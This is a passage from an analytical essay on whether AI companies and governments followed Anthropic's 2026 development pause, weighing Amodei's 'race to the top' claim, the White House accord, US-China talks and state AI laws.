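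A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a memo. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. But Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, which could have led several companies to pick the same day. A policy proposal is also hard to write in a few hours. Altman and Brockman's rule would bind everyone, but it would require nothing of OpenAI until somebody enforced it.

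OpenAI has also asked members of Congress whether companies could lawfully slow down together, according to the Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

### How Amodei thinks influence works

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and it has little to do with evidence of danger or fear of looking foolish. He says it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead.

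This influence works through incentives, since a rival copies the practice to stop losing staff. It should work for practices that recruits can see and care about, such as having evaluators in the building. The only evidence for it is Amodei's recollection, and he has an interest in the claim because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build powerful AI. Other companies could test the claim by checking whether they changed practices after candidates mentioned them when declining offers.

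Investors could also change what a company gains or loses by pausing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But the company was joining a major stock index at the close, which forces some funds to buy, so a rival couldn't conclude from the rise that investors reward restraint.

### Governments

Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of the September essay, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. He also said that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Neither response treated a leading developer's alarm as evidence of danger.

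On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This resembles Anthropic's first step but leaves out the employee-like access. Meta and Nvidia signed although their heads had not joined the call to slow down, which suggests the accord required less of them than Amodei had asked for. Because all six signed on the same day at the president's invitation, we can't tell from the signatures who influenced whom. The accord is voluntary, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

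During Xi Jinping's visit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. They acted jointly, so neither state followed the other. The channel could still matter if it carried convincing evidence of danger. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting once it expects a catastrophe to do more damage, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it stop.

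Limits on training are harder to agree on. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not tests underground. Training an AI system, like testing underground, is harder for other countries to detect.

The main laws on advanced AI came before the summer's accidents. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, in September 2025. New York is the clearest case of one government following another. Its legislature passed a bill in June 2025, but the governor had it rewritten to resemble California's law before she signed it that December, and she said it built on California's framework. No accident explains the change. However, AI companies that wanted a single set of rules had lobbied for it, so New York may have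 copied California to suit them rather than because it took California's law as evidence of danger.

### What would show that one developer followed another

The clearest sign of one lab following another would be a rival delaying a training run, and giving up some of its lead, without having had an accident itself. Outside evaluators would have to be able to confirm this, because a company could otherwise describe an ordinary technical delay as caution. More statements of support would add little, since the lab heads have already endorsed one another within hours.

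Internal records would be more useful than the dates of public statements. Minutes from OpenAI's August meetings would show whether anyone had suggested evaluators with employee-like access before Amodei did. If California's lawsuit goes far enough, the state's lawyers may obtain them.

A rival could also respond to a pause by speeding up, as in the game where continuing alone gives the best result. A decision to speed up would be evidence of this only if it came after the rival learnt of the delay. The rival could have learnt of it as early as October.

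Anthropic's next decision will also test whether it follows its competitors. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. METR's staff are inside the company partly to check whether it keeps its commitments, so they may be able to say when pretraining began and whether Anthropic started because its safeguards were ready or because a competitor's new model made it unwilling to wait.
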